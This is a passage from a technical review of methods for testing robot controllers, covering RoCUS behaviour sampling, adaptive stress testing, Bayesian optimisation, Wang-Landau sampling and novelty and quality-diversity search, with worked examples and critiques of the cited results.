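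Here $\Gamma$ equals 1 on the obstacle's surface and grows with distance from it. At the surface the first factor is zero, so the robot can only slide along the obstacle. Far away both factors are close to 1, and the robot heads for its target as if the obstacle weren't there. Huber, Billard and Slotine proposed this version in 2019 and showed that a single point moving this way reaches its target without hitting anything, as long as the obstacles have suitable shapes.

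The fourth controller is the RRT planner from earlier sections, which grows a tree of random points until a branch reaches the target. For the arm, each point is a set of seven joint angles.

### Crossing an arena

The robot drives from the lower left corner of a square arena, 2.4 wide, to the upper right. Fifteen random points create the obstacles. Each point adds a smooth bump to an imaginary surface, and the arena is solid wherever that surface rises above a fixed height. A lone point makes a disc with a radius of about 0.065, and points close together merge into larger, irregular shapes.

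Zhou and colleagues compared three controllers on this job, leaving out reinforcement learning. The table gives the average of each behaviour over ordinary tasks, then over the sampled ones. Legibility measures how easily an onlooker could tell where the robot is going. It equals 1 if the robot always points straight at its target.

| Behaviour | Request | Dynamical system | Imitation | RRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
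| Straight-line deviation | Zero | 0.256 → 0.084 | 0.378 → 0.301 | 0.470 → 0.162 |
| Average jerk (thousandths) | Zero | 1.84 → 1.46 | 0.70 → 0.32 | 0.42 → 0.28 |
| Obstacle clearance | Zero | 0.309 → 0.229 | 0.262 → 0.218 | 0.312 → 0.241 |
| Obstacle clearance | Maximum | 0.309 → 0.611 | 0.262 → 0.387 | 0.312 → 0.442 |
| Legibility | Minimum | 0.819 → 0.650 | 0.877 → 0.784 | 0.798 → 0.669 |

Every average moved in the requested direction, so the sampler worked. The numbers also allow some comparisons between controllers. For instance, the dynamical system's smoothest runs had about twice the jerk of the imitation network's ordinary runs, so choosing easier layouts won't make the dynamical system as smooth as the network. But Zhou and colleagues learned most from looking at the sampled paths and obstacle positions.

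Some of the results were unsurprising. The dynamical system was least legible when obstacles filled the centre and forced it into a long detour. Its clearance was smallest when obstacles crowded around the start and the target, and largest when they clumped in the middle, where it could avoid them by turning hard left or right.

For RRT, sampling for nearly straight paths produced layouts with an open corridor along the diagonal and obstacles on either side, as one would expect from a planner that tries the direct route first. The dynamical system's layouts had a similar corridor, but obstacles were slightly more common than usual at its two ends, where they should be in the way.

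Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the "tail effect", a known quirk of the formula. The two factors depend on how close the obstacle is, but not on whether the robot has already passed it. Suppose the robot has just passed a round obstacle and is two radii from its centre, so that $\Gamma=2$, and the direction to the target is 45 degrees from the line leading straight out from the centre. The formula halves the outward part of the velocity and multiplies the sideways part by 1.5, so the robot moves at about 72 degrees to that line. It curls round behind the obstacle although nothing blocks its way. An obstacle at the end of the corridor can therefore pull the path back towards the diagonal.

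A designer could have learned about the tail effect from the earlier literature, and there is a published way to remove it. The samples also showed that the effect matters in this arena, and that some of the dynamical system's straightest paths depend on having an obstacle nearby, which could be dangerous on a real robot with imprecise motors.

### The imitation network's two habits

The imitation network's straightest paths mostly passed to the left of the diagonal. A Markov chain that starts on one side and stays there can easily make the paths look biased when they aren't, so Zhou and colleagues restarted the sampler many times, and the bias appeared every time. Nothing in the network's design favours one side, so they conclude that chance in the training examples or in the training itself must have caused the bias.

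They didn't separate those two causes, which one could do by training several networks on the same examples from different random starting weights. If some leaned right, the cause would be the training. If all leaned left, the cause would be the examples, and adding a mirror image of each example should remove the bias.

The sampled obstacles also lay very close to the robot's path, as if the robot were steering towards them. Zhou and colleagues traced this to how they had prepared the training examples. RRT paths are jagged, so a smoothing program repeatedly moved each point to the midpoint of its two neighbours unless this caused a collision. This shortened the path until it pressed against the obstacles, like a string pulled tight, and the network learned to drive close to obstacles too.

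This explanation also fits the averages on unselected tasks, where the imitation network's clearance was 0.262, about 15% less than that of the other two controllers. A benchmark that measured clearance could therefore also have shown that this controller keeps the robot close to obstacles, but a tester without inside knowledge would have had to guess why.

Sampling for straight paths reduced the imitation network's average deviation by only 20%, compared with about two-thirds for the other controllers. The simplest explanation is that the network tends to swing left, so it rarely drives straight whatever the layout.

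The tolerance rule may have contributed. RoCUS widens the tolerance until the band around the target, here zero deviation, contains a fixed share of ordinary runs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the imitation network never deviates by less than 0.25 and that the band must reach 0.28 to include enough runs. Then $\sigma$ is 0.16, and a run with the average deviation of 0.378 still gets 29% of the weight of a run at the edge of the band. Average runs are far more common, so they would make up much of the sample. A smaller volume $\alpha$ would hardly help, because the band can never be narrower than 0.25. The tester would do better to set the target at 0.25, which the controller can achieve. Until someone tries this, 0.301 shouldn't be taken as the straightest that the network can do.

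The network also gets stuck at obstacles in about 10% of runs, because it has no memory and senses only what is around it. This could affect the samples. The deviation formula uses a straight line to wherever the robot ends up, so a robot that drives directly into an obstacle and stays there can score as very straight. An auditor should check whether each sampled run reached the target.

### Reaching under a table divider

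In the other task, a Franka Panda arm with seven joints stands at the long side of a table with a T-shaped divider. The arm starts above the table and must reach a random point under the divider, to the left or right of the upright. Zhou and colleagues tested the reinforcement-learning network, RRT and the dynamical system in the PyBullet simulator.

The first samples were of targets that the hand could reach with the least travel. Those for the reinforcement-learning network covered both sides, while those for RRT were mostly on the left. RRT searches for straight lines between sets of joint angles. From the starting pose, it can reach some targets on the left in one straight line, but every target on the right requires at least one intermediate stop. The arm isn't symmetrical, so its joints have less room to move on the right, even though the table and divider are nearly symmetrical.

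RRT also takes long routes in general. With RRT, the robot's hand travelled an average of 3.74 simulator units for ordinary targets, compared with 0.96 with the learned network. For the sampled targets, the averages were 1.19 with RRT and 0.69 with the network.

Zhou and colleagues then looked for misleading motions, in which the hand first moves towards the wrong side of the divider. RRT produced these for targets all over the right side, but on the left mainly for targets far at the back. They found none for the learned network in 2,000 targets. If those targets were random draws, the network probably produces such motions in fewer than one run in 600. They had expected a result like this, since training had rewarded the network for getting closer to the target.

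The dynamical system did much worse than the other two, and the audit led to a repair. Its formula steers a single point, the tip of the hand. A separate program then solves the inverse kinematics, finding joint angles that put the hand where the formula specifies. Because the hand isn't a point, Zhou and colleagues made the divider larger in the formula than in the simulator to keep the hand clear. They extended the edges of its top by 10 cm, about half the longest side of the hand, and widened the upright by 7 cm. In simulation, the hand reached the target every time when it moved by itself, but less than 15% of the time with the whole arm attached.

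Zhou and colleagues used RoCUS to sample the controller's most successful runs, those in which the hand ended up as close as possible to its target. All of the targets in these runs were on the left, which suggested that the arm's body was causing the failures on the right. The formula was steering the hand around the divider correctly, but the forearm or elbow was catching on the edges, which was more likely on the right because the arm is asymmetric. They extended the edges to 20 cm in the formula, so the hand took a wider path around the divider and brought the rest of the arm with it. When they sampled the most successful runs again, the targets were on both sides.

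The successful runs provided the clue, and the failed runs would have been much less helpful. The two target regions are the same size, so if at most 15% of runs succeed and all of these are on the left, at least 41% of the failures are on the left too. Someone studying the failures would have seen the arm getting stuck on both sides and might well have looked for a fault in the formula. When a controller fails most of the time, it makes sense to ask what the successful runs have in common, although safety tests usually concentrate on failures.

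Finding these exceptions didn't require a sampler, though. The important step was deciding to look at successes and plot where they were. A hundred random targets would have taken about two minutes at the speeds that Zhou and colleagues report. If ten had succeeded, the odds of all ten being on the same side by chance would have been about one in 500. Only three numbers describe a target, so a grid of 1,000 targets would have covered the whole space in under 20 minutes.

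The evidence for the repair is also incomplete. Zhou and colleagues say that the success rate improved drastically but give no new figure. The symmetry of the best runs doesn't show how often the controller succeeds, because a controller that succeeded on 5% of targets on each side would look symmetrical too. The wider margin may also put some targets out of reach. The researchers had earlier rejected treating the hand as a sphere with a radius of about 21 cm because it would have ruled out too many targets under the divider. The new margin is almost as large, although it applies only to the edges. It would be useful to know how many targets the arm can still reach.

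The arena is the better test of the method, because its thirty coordinates are too many to cover with a grid. But both tasks are small and run entirely in simulation. Zhou and colleagues chose the behaviours, built the controllers and interpreted the pictures themselves, and did not test whether engineers who hadn't built the controllers would draw the same conclusions from the samples.

### A pushing arm

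A later project at MIT took up the same idea and tried its results on a real arm. Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, sample conditions $y$ under which a given design $x$ performs badly:

$$p(y\mid x)\;\propto\; p(y)\,e^{J(x,y)}.$$

The prior $p(y)$ describes how likely the conditions are, and $J$ is the cost of what happens. The weight has no upper limit, unlike the score in RoCUS's maximal mode. A failure whose cost is two units higher gets about seven times the weight, and if the engineer doubles all the costs, it gets about 55 times the weight. The mix of common and severe failures therefore depends on how the engineer scales the costs. RoCUS avoids this dependence by standardising the behaviour first.

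In one of Dawson and Fan's tests, an arm has to push an object aside without knocking it over. Seven numbers describe the conditions, including the object's friction, how its weight is distributed and the errors in the robot's measurements. The program alternates between sampling conditions in which the current controller fails and sampling controllers that work in those conditions. On a real Franka arm, the original controller knocked over a bottle because it didn't account for uncertainty about the centre of mass. The repaired one pushed the bottle aside without knocking it over. This shows that a failure found in simulation can also occur on a real robot. But Dawson and Fan describe only one failed and one successful push, which isn't enough to measure how much more reliable the arm became.

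### Robot foundation models

Since 2024, much of the research on robot arms has moved to vision-language-action models, which are large neural networks trained on recordings of many robots doing many tasks. They take camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the bowl next to the plate", and output movements. Recent audits of these models search through scenes much as RoCUS does, but most look for failures and don't weight the scenes by how likely they are.

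*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three such models on ten simulated pick-and-place tasks. In each scene, 25 numbers set the positions of the objects, the camera and the light, and some of the colours. If a change meant the instruction no longer matched the scene, for instance by moving the bowl away from the plate, a repair program moved the objects back just far enough to fix it. The search favoured scenes in which the model often failed and scenes that produced an unusual pattern of activity inside the network. Because it read this activity directly, it isn't a black-box method.

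The three models succeeded on 96% to 98% of the standard tasks. On scenes from the search, the success rate of the strongest, π0.5, fell from 98.4% to 38.0%. The rates for the other two, π0-FAST and OpenVLA-OFT, fell to 54.8% and 47.2%.

These lower figures come partly from how Zhao and colleagues selected the scenes. They ran each scene four times and kept it only if the model both succeeded and failed at least once. Every scene they kept therefore had a success rate of 25%, 50% or 75% in those runs, so an average between 25% and 75% was almost certain for any model. The result shows that π0.5 is unreliable on many scenes, but not how often a user would encounter one.

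A side experiment in the same paper shows how much the results depend on the choice of scenes. When the program drew all 25 numbers evenly from their full permitted ranges, the models failed so consistently that few scenes passed the selection. With 3,200 runs, enough for 800 scenes, π0-FAST had no scenes where it succeeded on some runs and failed on others, OpenVLA-OFT had about 29 and π0.5 had about 179. When the program drew scenes close to the standard ones, the two stronger models seldom failed. The same model can look nearly perfect or nearly useless depending on the prior, so a Bayesian audit would need a defensible estimate of how much kitchens and cameras really vary.

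*FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler setting, in which a simulated robot has to pick up one of seven objects, such as an apple or a spoon. The program trains a second model on the results so far to predict which scenes the robot will fail in. It scores each candidate scene by a mixture of this prediction and the scene's distance from those already tried. Distance gets most of the weight at first, but by the end the prediction gets 85%. GR00T-N1.6, one of the four models tested, succeeded in 64.4% of a baseline set of tests and 34.7% of the tests chosen this way.

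The drop measures how well the search finds failures. The robot would do no worse in any given scene. A posterior sampler wouldn't reveal the overall failure rate either, but with a realistic prior it would show which failing scenes are common, which a developer needs to know to decide what to fix first.

An audit also can't find a problem with something it never varies. Neither search changes the shapes of objects, for example, but *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) does. It looks for the smallest deformation that makes a robot's grasp fail, starting from 22 common objects that the robot can already grasp at least a quarter of the time.

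### Real trials and trust in simulators

RoCUS could in principle be used on a physical robot, since it needs only the result of each run, but the number of runs would make this difficult. A chain of 10,000 steps at one trial a minute would take about a week of nonstop running, and somebody would have to reset the table after each trial.

In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) show how much can be learned from fewer trials. They ran 2,331 trials on a real robot, more than 700 for each of three tasks. They varied the object's position on an 11-by-11 grid, the table height (one, two or three inches above the robot's platform) and the camera position (behind, to the right, or in between). They scored each trial on a scale, such as 0 to 10, rather than as a pass or fail.

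They then used these results to test whether a program could have learned the same things from fewer trials. The program fits a statistical model to the scores so far. The model predicts the score of every untried arrangement and how uncertain each prediction is. The program then chooses the trial whose result should reduce the uncertainty most. With a budget of 100 trials, this typically saved 20 to 40 trials compared with choosing at random.

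Liao and colleagues map the robot's performance and don't sample from a posterior, but a tester could use such a map to draw posterior samples without running a Markov chain. Each task has only a few hundred arrangements, so a computer could multiply each one's prior probability by a measure of how closely its predicted score matches the requested score, then draw arrangements in proportion to the results. The predictions would be the weak point, because a model that fills in the gaps between trials assumes that nearby arrangements give similar results. It could therefore miss a small, isolated spot where the robot fails.

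Simulated trials are much easier to run, but their results don't always carry over. Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, fine-tuned GR00T-N1.6 on a standard set of tasks and measured a success rate of 97.65% in one simulator. The same network then failed all 68 industrial scenarios in another. Kim attributes this to a gap between simulators, but the scenarios may instead have been harder or less familiar. Six other vision-language-action models also scored zero on them, while a hand-written controller scored 100%. A mistake in connecting the learned models to the new simulator could also explain why they all failed. Whatever the cause, an audit in either simulator alone would have given a very misleading picture of this network.

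A neural network trained on video to predict what is likely to happen next can replace the simulator. *StressDream* (2026) uses such a network for six manipulation tasks that involve a lot of contact. It steers the random numbers used to generate each video towards an outcome that the tester describes in words. The results stayed plausible in the published examples. For instance, the program didn't produce sweets spilling from a closed bag when asked to. The network serves as the prior, so the audit can only include accidents to which the network assigns some probability.

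Many newer controllers also use random numbers, so the same scene can lead to different actions. RoCUS gives little weight to actions that depend on improbable random numbers. *Guided Discovery of New Behaviors using Diffusion Policies* (2026) instead looks for actions that a controller could take but rarely does. In a task where a robot hangs up a tool, it found runs in which the robot dropped the tool towards the hook from mid-air, and a real robot could repeat the motion. In a simulated kitchen, it found successful orders of doing the chores that made up about 1% of ordinary runs. An audit that runs each scene only once will usually miss such behaviour, however well it chooses the scenes.

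## How does it differ from looking for worst cases or for novelty?

The simplest alternative to a Markov chain is to run the controller on N random tasks and keep the k runs that show the behaviour most strongly. Zhou and colleagues tried this top-k selection on the dynamical system in the arena, looking for its straightest paths. When N was large compared with k, the selected paths were very straight but very similar. The corridor along the diagonal was completely open, and the obstacles at its two ends, which had pointed to the tail effect, were missing. When N was small, the corridor pattern didn't stand out.

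They illustrate the problem with the example of a car that swerves most for a farm animal, less for a pedestrian and least for a dangling branch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one drive in 10,000 involves an animal, one in 100 a pedestrian and one in 50 a branch, and that the tester keeps the ten drives with the largest swerves. If the tester runs 200 random drives, those ten will be about two with pedestrians, four with branches and four uneventful ones. With 1,000 drives, nearly all ten will involve pedestrians, and with several hundred thousand, all ten will involve farm animals.

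This happens because k stays fixed while N grows. If the tester kept the top 3% instead, the mix would be the same for any large N, with about two branches for every pedestrian and one animal in every 300 drives. In RoCUS, the volume α corresponds to this share, so top-k selection with k = αN is a cruder version of the same idea. The paper's objection to a large N applies only when the tester chooses N and k separately.

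Top-k selection treats every run above the cut-off as equally important and discards a run that falls just short, while RoCUS lowers the weight gradually. Top-k selection also discards N − k runs, which Zhou and colleagues consider very inefficient.

The inefficiency of random sampling matters less when the behaviour is fairly common. Random runs need no burn-in or tuning, and a tester can spread them over any number of machines. The tester can also sort the same 10,000 runs first by jerk, then by clearance, then by legibility, whereas each behaviour needs its own chain. RoCUS requires a batch of random runs anyway to set its tolerance, so it makes sense to sort those before starting a chain.

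### Searching for a failure

A program can use the result of each run to choose the next, rather than waiting for extreme runs to turn up. Engineers who test aircraft and self-driving cars have developed many such searches. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish three aims. Let $x$ be the disturbances during a run, such as gusts or the movements of other vehicles, and $p(x)$ their probability density.

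- **Falsification** looks for any $x$ that makes the system fail.
- **Most-likely failure analysis** looks for the failing $x$ with the highest $p(x)$.
- **Failure probability estimation** calculates how often the system fails when $x$ follows $p(x)$. When failures are rare, this usually takes importance sampling, which oversamples dangerous runs and corrects for it afterwards.

A falsification program needs a cost that falls as the system gets closer to failing. For collisions, this can be the smallest distance between the two vehicles. For more complicated rules, engineers often use robustness, which measures how far a run is from breaking the rule. Take the rule that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. If $d_h$ and $d_v$ are the two distances, the robustness is

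$$\rho=\min_t\ \max\big(d_h(t)-500,\ d_v(t)-100\big).$$

The robustness is negative if the aircraft break the rule at any moment. Corso and colleagues warn that quantities with large values can dominate it. If two aircraft never come closer than 5,000 feet horizontally and fly at nearly the same altitude, the robustness is 4,500 or more, and small changes in altitude don't affect it. The program then receives no information that the aircraft are already too close vertically.

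Falsification does not use $p(x)$, so it can easily return an unlikely case such as the farm animal at 60 miles an hour. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out that some failure is almost always possible. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into our lane too late for any controller to avoid the crash.

### Adaptive stress testing

Lee and colleagues therefore look for the most likely failure. They use reinforcement learning to train a program that chooses the disturbance $x_t$ at each moment $t$, when the simulation is in state $s_t$. The program receives the reward

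$$R=\begin{cases}R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure}\\ -d & \text{if it ends without one}\\ \log p(x_t\mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step,}\end{cases}$$

where $d$ is the distance by which the run missed a failure. Adding up the logarithms gives the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability. If $R_E$ is large enough, the best total reward therefore goes to the most likely sequence that ends in a failure. All failures earn the same $R_E$, so their severity makes no difference.

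Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. They had only the compiled software, so they could not see its internal state. Their program controlled the simulator by choosing seeds for its random number generator, and could return to an earlier moment by replaying those seeds. RoCUS replays a planner's random points in much the same way.

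The search ran 2,000 simulations for each of 100 starting encounters between two aircraft, and found a near mid-air collision in 18 of the encounters. This 18% is not an accident rate, because the starting positions were likely to lead to a conflict and the search was steering the aircraft towards each other. In large sets of simulated encounters, ACAS X made near mid-air collisions 17% to 54% less likely than the system it was designed to replace.

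Several failures occurred because the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the pilot took to respond, so a pilot told to climb started climbing from below the other aircraft. Other failures were implausible. In one, an aircraft turned unusually fast while the other was descending steeply, a combination that Lee and colleagues call operationally very unlikely. The search had found the most likely failure it could from that starting position, but from some positions every failure is unlikely. A sampler that drew starting positions and disturbances together would give such encounters little weight.

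The other 82 encounters are hard to interpret because, as Lee and colleagues note, a search that finds no failure may have missed one, or there may have been none to find.

The method can also compare two systems by running both on the same seeds and rewarding the program when the new system fails and the old one doesn't. An engineer can use this to check whether an update has introduced new problems.

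Later researchers replaced the original tree search with neural networks. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning found failures more efficiently than tree search, and that the failures were more likely to occur. But Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) observe in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* that a program rewarded for likely disturbances may learn to choose only those and never reach a failure. The miss distance $d$ usually prevents this, but not every system has a useful one. They used Go-Explore, an algorithm that stores promising situations and returns to them to explore further. It found collisions between a car and a pedestrian without using the distance between them, in scenarios that other reinforcement-learning methods couldn't solve.

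A recent application shows how much the results depend on the definition of "likely". In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) trained a program to steer two ships so that a third ship, equipped with a collision-avoidance system, would hit one of them. A version that could remember earlier observations caused a collision in 68 of its 100 training scenarios, compared with 58 and 54 for two versions without memory. The reward penalised sharp changes of course and encouraged the ships to aim for an interception, but did not use the probability of real ships' movements. The resulting collisions therefore involve smooth steering, but also deliberate interceptions, which captains rarely attempt.

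### When is one failure enough?

One failure is enough to show that a system breaks a rule it must never break. If any collision under permitted conditions would stop a release, the developer doesn't need to know whether the collision is typical. The same is true for systems that face attackers. A developer who has just repaired a fault can also learn a lot from a search that quickly finds another.

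A single failure is misleading if the developer assumes the system usually fails that way. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that a falsification search often settles on just one failure, for example the likeliest or the worst, and doesn't explore the rest.

The single most likely failure can belong to an uncommon kind. Suppose a robot can drop a glass in one way, with a probability of 1 in 10,000. It can also knock the glass over in 1,000 slightly different ways, each with a probability of 1 in a million. The drop is 100 times as likely as any one of these, so a search for the most likely failure returns the drop. But the 1,000 ways of knocking the glass over have a combined probability of 1 in 1,000, which is ten times that of the drop, so about ten in every eleven samples from the failure distribution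 show the robot knocking the glass over.

The most likely failure also tends to have unrealistically little noise. If a sensor has random errors at every moment, the most likely failing sequence has errors near zero except where a larger one is needed to cause the failure, whereas in real failures the sensor is noisy throughout.

### Bayesian optimisation

Reinforcement learning can take millions of simulated steps. Bayesian optimisation is for problems where each run takes so much time or money that the tester can do only a few dozen or a few hundred. Like the program that Liao and colleagues used for robot trials, it fits a statistical model, called a surrogate, to the results so far and uses its predictions to choose the next task. It is Bayesian because the surrogate starts with a prior over possible relationships between task and behaviour and updates it after every run. The prior in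 behaviour sampling instead describes which tasks are realistic.

The surrogate is usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar tasks lead to similar behaviour. Suppose that before any runs, the behaviour on every task has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the behaviours on two neighbouring tasks have a correlation of 0.8. If a run on the first task gives exactly 2, the prediction for the second becomes 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-0.8^2}=0.6$. For a distant task whose behaviour has a correlation of 0.1 with that of the first, the prediction is 0.2 and the standard deviation stays at nearly 1.

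The program then chooses the next task using a rule called the acquisition function, which balances tasks with high predictions against tasks with uncertain ones. In Thompson sampling, the program draws one complete function at random from those plausible under the surrogate, and runs the task where that function is highest. As the surrogate's uncertainty falls, the runs gather around the maximum.

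The method returns the most extreme task it found, so it is another way to find a single worst case. The surrogate can be more useful than that task, because it covers the tasks in between. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) estimates how often a system fails, and also finds individual failures, including the most likely one.

Bayesian optimisation has trouble with many variables. Perera, Neumann and Neumann (2025), in *Trust Region-Based Bayesian Optimisation to Discover Diverse Solutions*, explain that with 20 or more variables, it may use all its evaluations exploring and never find a good solution. A common remedy is to search within a trust region, a box around the best point so far that grows after successes and shrinks after failures. The arena's obstacles have 30 coordinates, so a tester would probably need a trust region there.

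### Counting the inputs behind every output

The searches so far look for one end of the range of behaviours. Physicists have an algorithm that covers the whole range. Wang and Landau published it in 2001 to work out how many arrangements of a physical system have each possible energy. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm*, apply it to classifiers, with the classifier's output taking the place of the energy. The basic version works like this:

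1. Divide the range of outputs into bins. Give each bin a penalty $S$ and a visit counter, both starting at zero.
2. Change the current input slightly at random and run the model.
3. Accept the new input with probability $\min(1,\ e^{S_{\text{old}}-S_{\text{new}}})$, where the two penalties belong to the bins of the old and new outputs.
4. Add a fixed amount to the penalty of the bin where the chain now is, and add one to its counter.
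5. When all the counters are roughly equal, reset them to zero and halve the fixed amount, but keep the penalties. Continue until the amount is very small.

Suppose bin A contains 1,000 times as many inputs as bin B. At first the chain is almost always in A, so A's penalty rises and the chain becomes more likely to leave. Once A's penalty is 6.9 higher than B's, the chain spends equal time in both, because $e^{-6.9}$ is about 1/1,000. After that, the two penalties rise together, so the differences between the final penalties show how many inputs each bin contains relative to the others.

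A single run also gives examples of every output, including the rare ones, because the chain eventually visits all the bins equally. With Bayes-TrEx, a tester has to run a new chain for each level of confidence.

Liu and colleagues tried this on a network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s and outputs a logit, the logarithm of the odds between the two digits. Nearly all possible images look like static, and the network gave most of them a logit of around −55, which means extreme confidence in one digit. When the program changed pixels at random, it covered only the logits from −55 to −53 in 60 million steps, which took about ten days. When it used the network's gradient to choose which pixel to change, it covered −55 to 18 within two rounds of the procedure. They also tested the gradient version on a network for black-and-white pictures of 5 by 5 pixels, and its results almost exactly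 matched those from trying all 33.5 million possible pictures.

The real test digits had logits between −20 and 12. Most possible images with logits in this range looked like static too, and Liu and colleagues found no recognisable digit in the hundreds of samples they inspected. As the logit rose, more of the samples had a black background, so the network may rely on the background to tell the digits apart.

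These results cover all possible images, counting every setting of the pixels equally, so we can learn very little from them about how the network behaves on handwriting. The faster version also needs gradients, and Liu and colleagues don't prove that it converges. Their run on a larger network had not fully converged.

An auditor could make the method more relevant by adding a prior. If $x$ is the current input and $x'$ the proposed one, the acceptance ratio becomes

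$$r=\frac{p(x')}{p(x)}\,e^{S_{\text{old}}-S_{\text{new}}}.$$

The penalties then estimate how often each behaviour occurs on realistic inputs. RoCUS needs this distribution to set its tolerance, but estimates it from random runs, which contain few rare values. Liu and colleagues didn't test this version. It might work without gradients when only a few numbers describe each input, as with the five latent variables of the Bayes-TrEx generators.

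### Searching for new behaviour

Novelty search also aims to cover the whole range of behaviours, but it doesn't count how many inputs lead to each one. It looks for inputs whose outcomes differ from those already found. *BEACON* (Tang, Chakrabarty and Paulson, 2024) motivates novelty search with the Duffing oscillator, a driven system that can come to rest, repeat a cycle or move chaotically, depending on its settings. Minimising a measure of chaos finds the settings where the system comes to rest, and maximising it finds the chaotic ones, but neither finds the cycles in between.

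Most novelty searches use evolutionary algorithms, which need thousands of runs. BEACON needs far fewer because it uses the tools of Bayesian optimisation. It fits Gaussian processes to the outcomes so far, then draws one plausible function $g$ from them, as in Thompson sampling. It chooses the input $x$ with the highest novelty score,

$$a(x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}\big(g(x),\ \mu(x_i^*)\big),$$

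where $x_1^*,\dots,x_k^*$ are the earlier inputs whose outcomes are closest to $g(x)$. The program compares $g(x)$ with the surrogate's estimates $\mu$ of those outcomes and not with the raw measurements, so that measurement noise doesn't count as novelty. It then runs the system on $x$, adds the result to the archive and repeats.

The journal version, *BEACON* (Tang, Chakrabarty and Paulson, 2026), tests this on artificial functions, materials, molecules and a maze. Searches usually started with 20 random inputs and then chose 80 to 300 more. The paper divides the range of outcomes into regions and measures success by the share of regions each method reached. On an artificial problem with two outputs, where most inputs give similar results, BEACON reached nearly 80% of the regions, while the other methods reached less than about 40%. In three searches through databases of porous materials,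 BEACON reached every region.

The maze is the closest of these tests to a robot audit. Eight numbers determine how a controller pushes a ball, which has 300 time steps to reach the goal. Getting closer to the goal can lead the ball into a dead end, so methods that maximise progress often get stuck. BEACON searched only for new final positions and was the only method to solve the maze in all 20 repetitions.

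BEACON did much worse with more variables. In *TR-BEACON*, a 2024 workshop paper, Tang, Chakrabarty and Paulson controlled the ball with a neural network that has 24 weights. BEACON solved this maze in 47% of repetitions and random search in 53%. An evolutionary novelty search solved it in 77%, while two Bayesian optimisers that maximised the reward solved it in 23%. TR-BEACON, which adds a trust region centred on the most novel result so far, solved it every time.

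Abrupt changes are another difficulty. According to the 2026 paper, a Gaussian process can smooth over them, and no search guided by such a model can reliably find a tiny region if the data contain no sign of it. A robot's behaviour can change abruptly whenever the robot might bump into something.

For an audit, it also matters whether the tester wants to find different behaviours or different causes of the same behaviour. If a car swerves equally badly for a pedestrian and for a branch, a novelty search that looks only at the swerve won't count the second case as new after finding the first. A posterior sampler can return both, in proportion to how common they are. The tester can partly solve this by including the cause in the outcome, and Tang and colleagues allow known features of the input to count towards novelty. But the tester then has to know in advance which features might matter.

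### The best example of each kind

Quality-diversity search combines novelty with a score. In MAP-Elites, a widely used version, the tester divides the possible behaviours into a grid, and the program keeps the highest-scoring input it has found for each cell. For the car, the cells could stand for combinations of speed and type of obstacle, and the score could be how badly the car swerves. The program would then keep the worst swerve it found for each obstacle, such as a pedestrian, a branch or a farm animal, at each speed. This avoids the problem of top-k selection, where one cause crowds out the rest, but it keeps as many swerves for farm animals as for pedestrians. Zhao and colleagues use a search of this kind to find scenes in which robot foundation models fail.

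*BOP-Elites* (Kent, Gaier and colleagues, 2023) uses Gaussian processes to predict both the score and the cell, so the search needs relatively few runs. Perera and colleagues say it does poorly with more than ten variables. They describe a newer method, ROBOT, that uses a separate trust region for each solution and keeps the solutions a minimum distance apart. ROBOT takes a lot of computation when the tester wants many solutions. Perera and colleagues' own methods run one trust region at a time and require each new solution to be far enough from those already found. They tested these methods on functions with up to 20 variables.

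These searches can also help a tester set up a sampler. For example, a novelty search could find how straight the imitation network's paths in the arena can get, so the tester could give the sampler a target the network can reach.

| Method | What it needs | What it returns | Does the output reflect how likely a situation is? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k selection | Many random runs | The k most extreme runs | Yes, above the cut-off |
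| Falsification | A measure of how close a run came to failing | Any failure | No |
| Adaptive stress testing | A probability for each disturbance, and usually a miss distance | The most likely failure it can find from a given start | For single runs, but not for kinds of failure |
| Bayesian optimisation | Few runs, few variables and fairly smooth behaviour | The most extreme task found, and a surrogate | No, unless the tester builds it into the objective |
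| Wang-Landau sampling | A long chain, and gradients if the input is large | The relative number of inputs behind each output, with examples | Only if the tester adds a prior |
| BEACON | Few runs and a way to measure the distance between outcomes | Examples of as many different outcomes as possible | No |
| Quality-diversity search | A score and a grid of behaviours | The best example for each cell | No |
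| Posterior sampling | A prior, a behaviour function and a tolerance | Many examples of one behaviour | Yes, if the chain reaches every mode |

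## What changes when failures are rare and episodes are long?

Thirty numbers describe a task in the arena, and they determine the whole run if the controller uses no random numbers. In many safety tests, disturbances such as gusts and sensor errors occur throughout, so the tester has to sample a sequence of them, $x=(x_1,\dots,x_T)$, with one entry for each of the $T$ time steps.

Let $p(x)$ be the probability density of a sequence, and let $\rho(x)$ be the robustness of the resulting run, such as the smallest distance between two cars. The system fails if the robustness is at or below a threshold $r$. The failure distribution is

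$$p(x\mid\text{fail})=\frac{\mathbf{1}[\rho(x)\le r]\;p(x)}{\mu}.$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a safe run, so the distribution drops the safe sequences and keeps the failing ones in their original proportions. The number $\mu$ is the total probability of failure. A Markov chain can be run without knowing $\mu$, but it is often the number a developer or regulator most wants to know.

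### Why random walks and plain runs struggle

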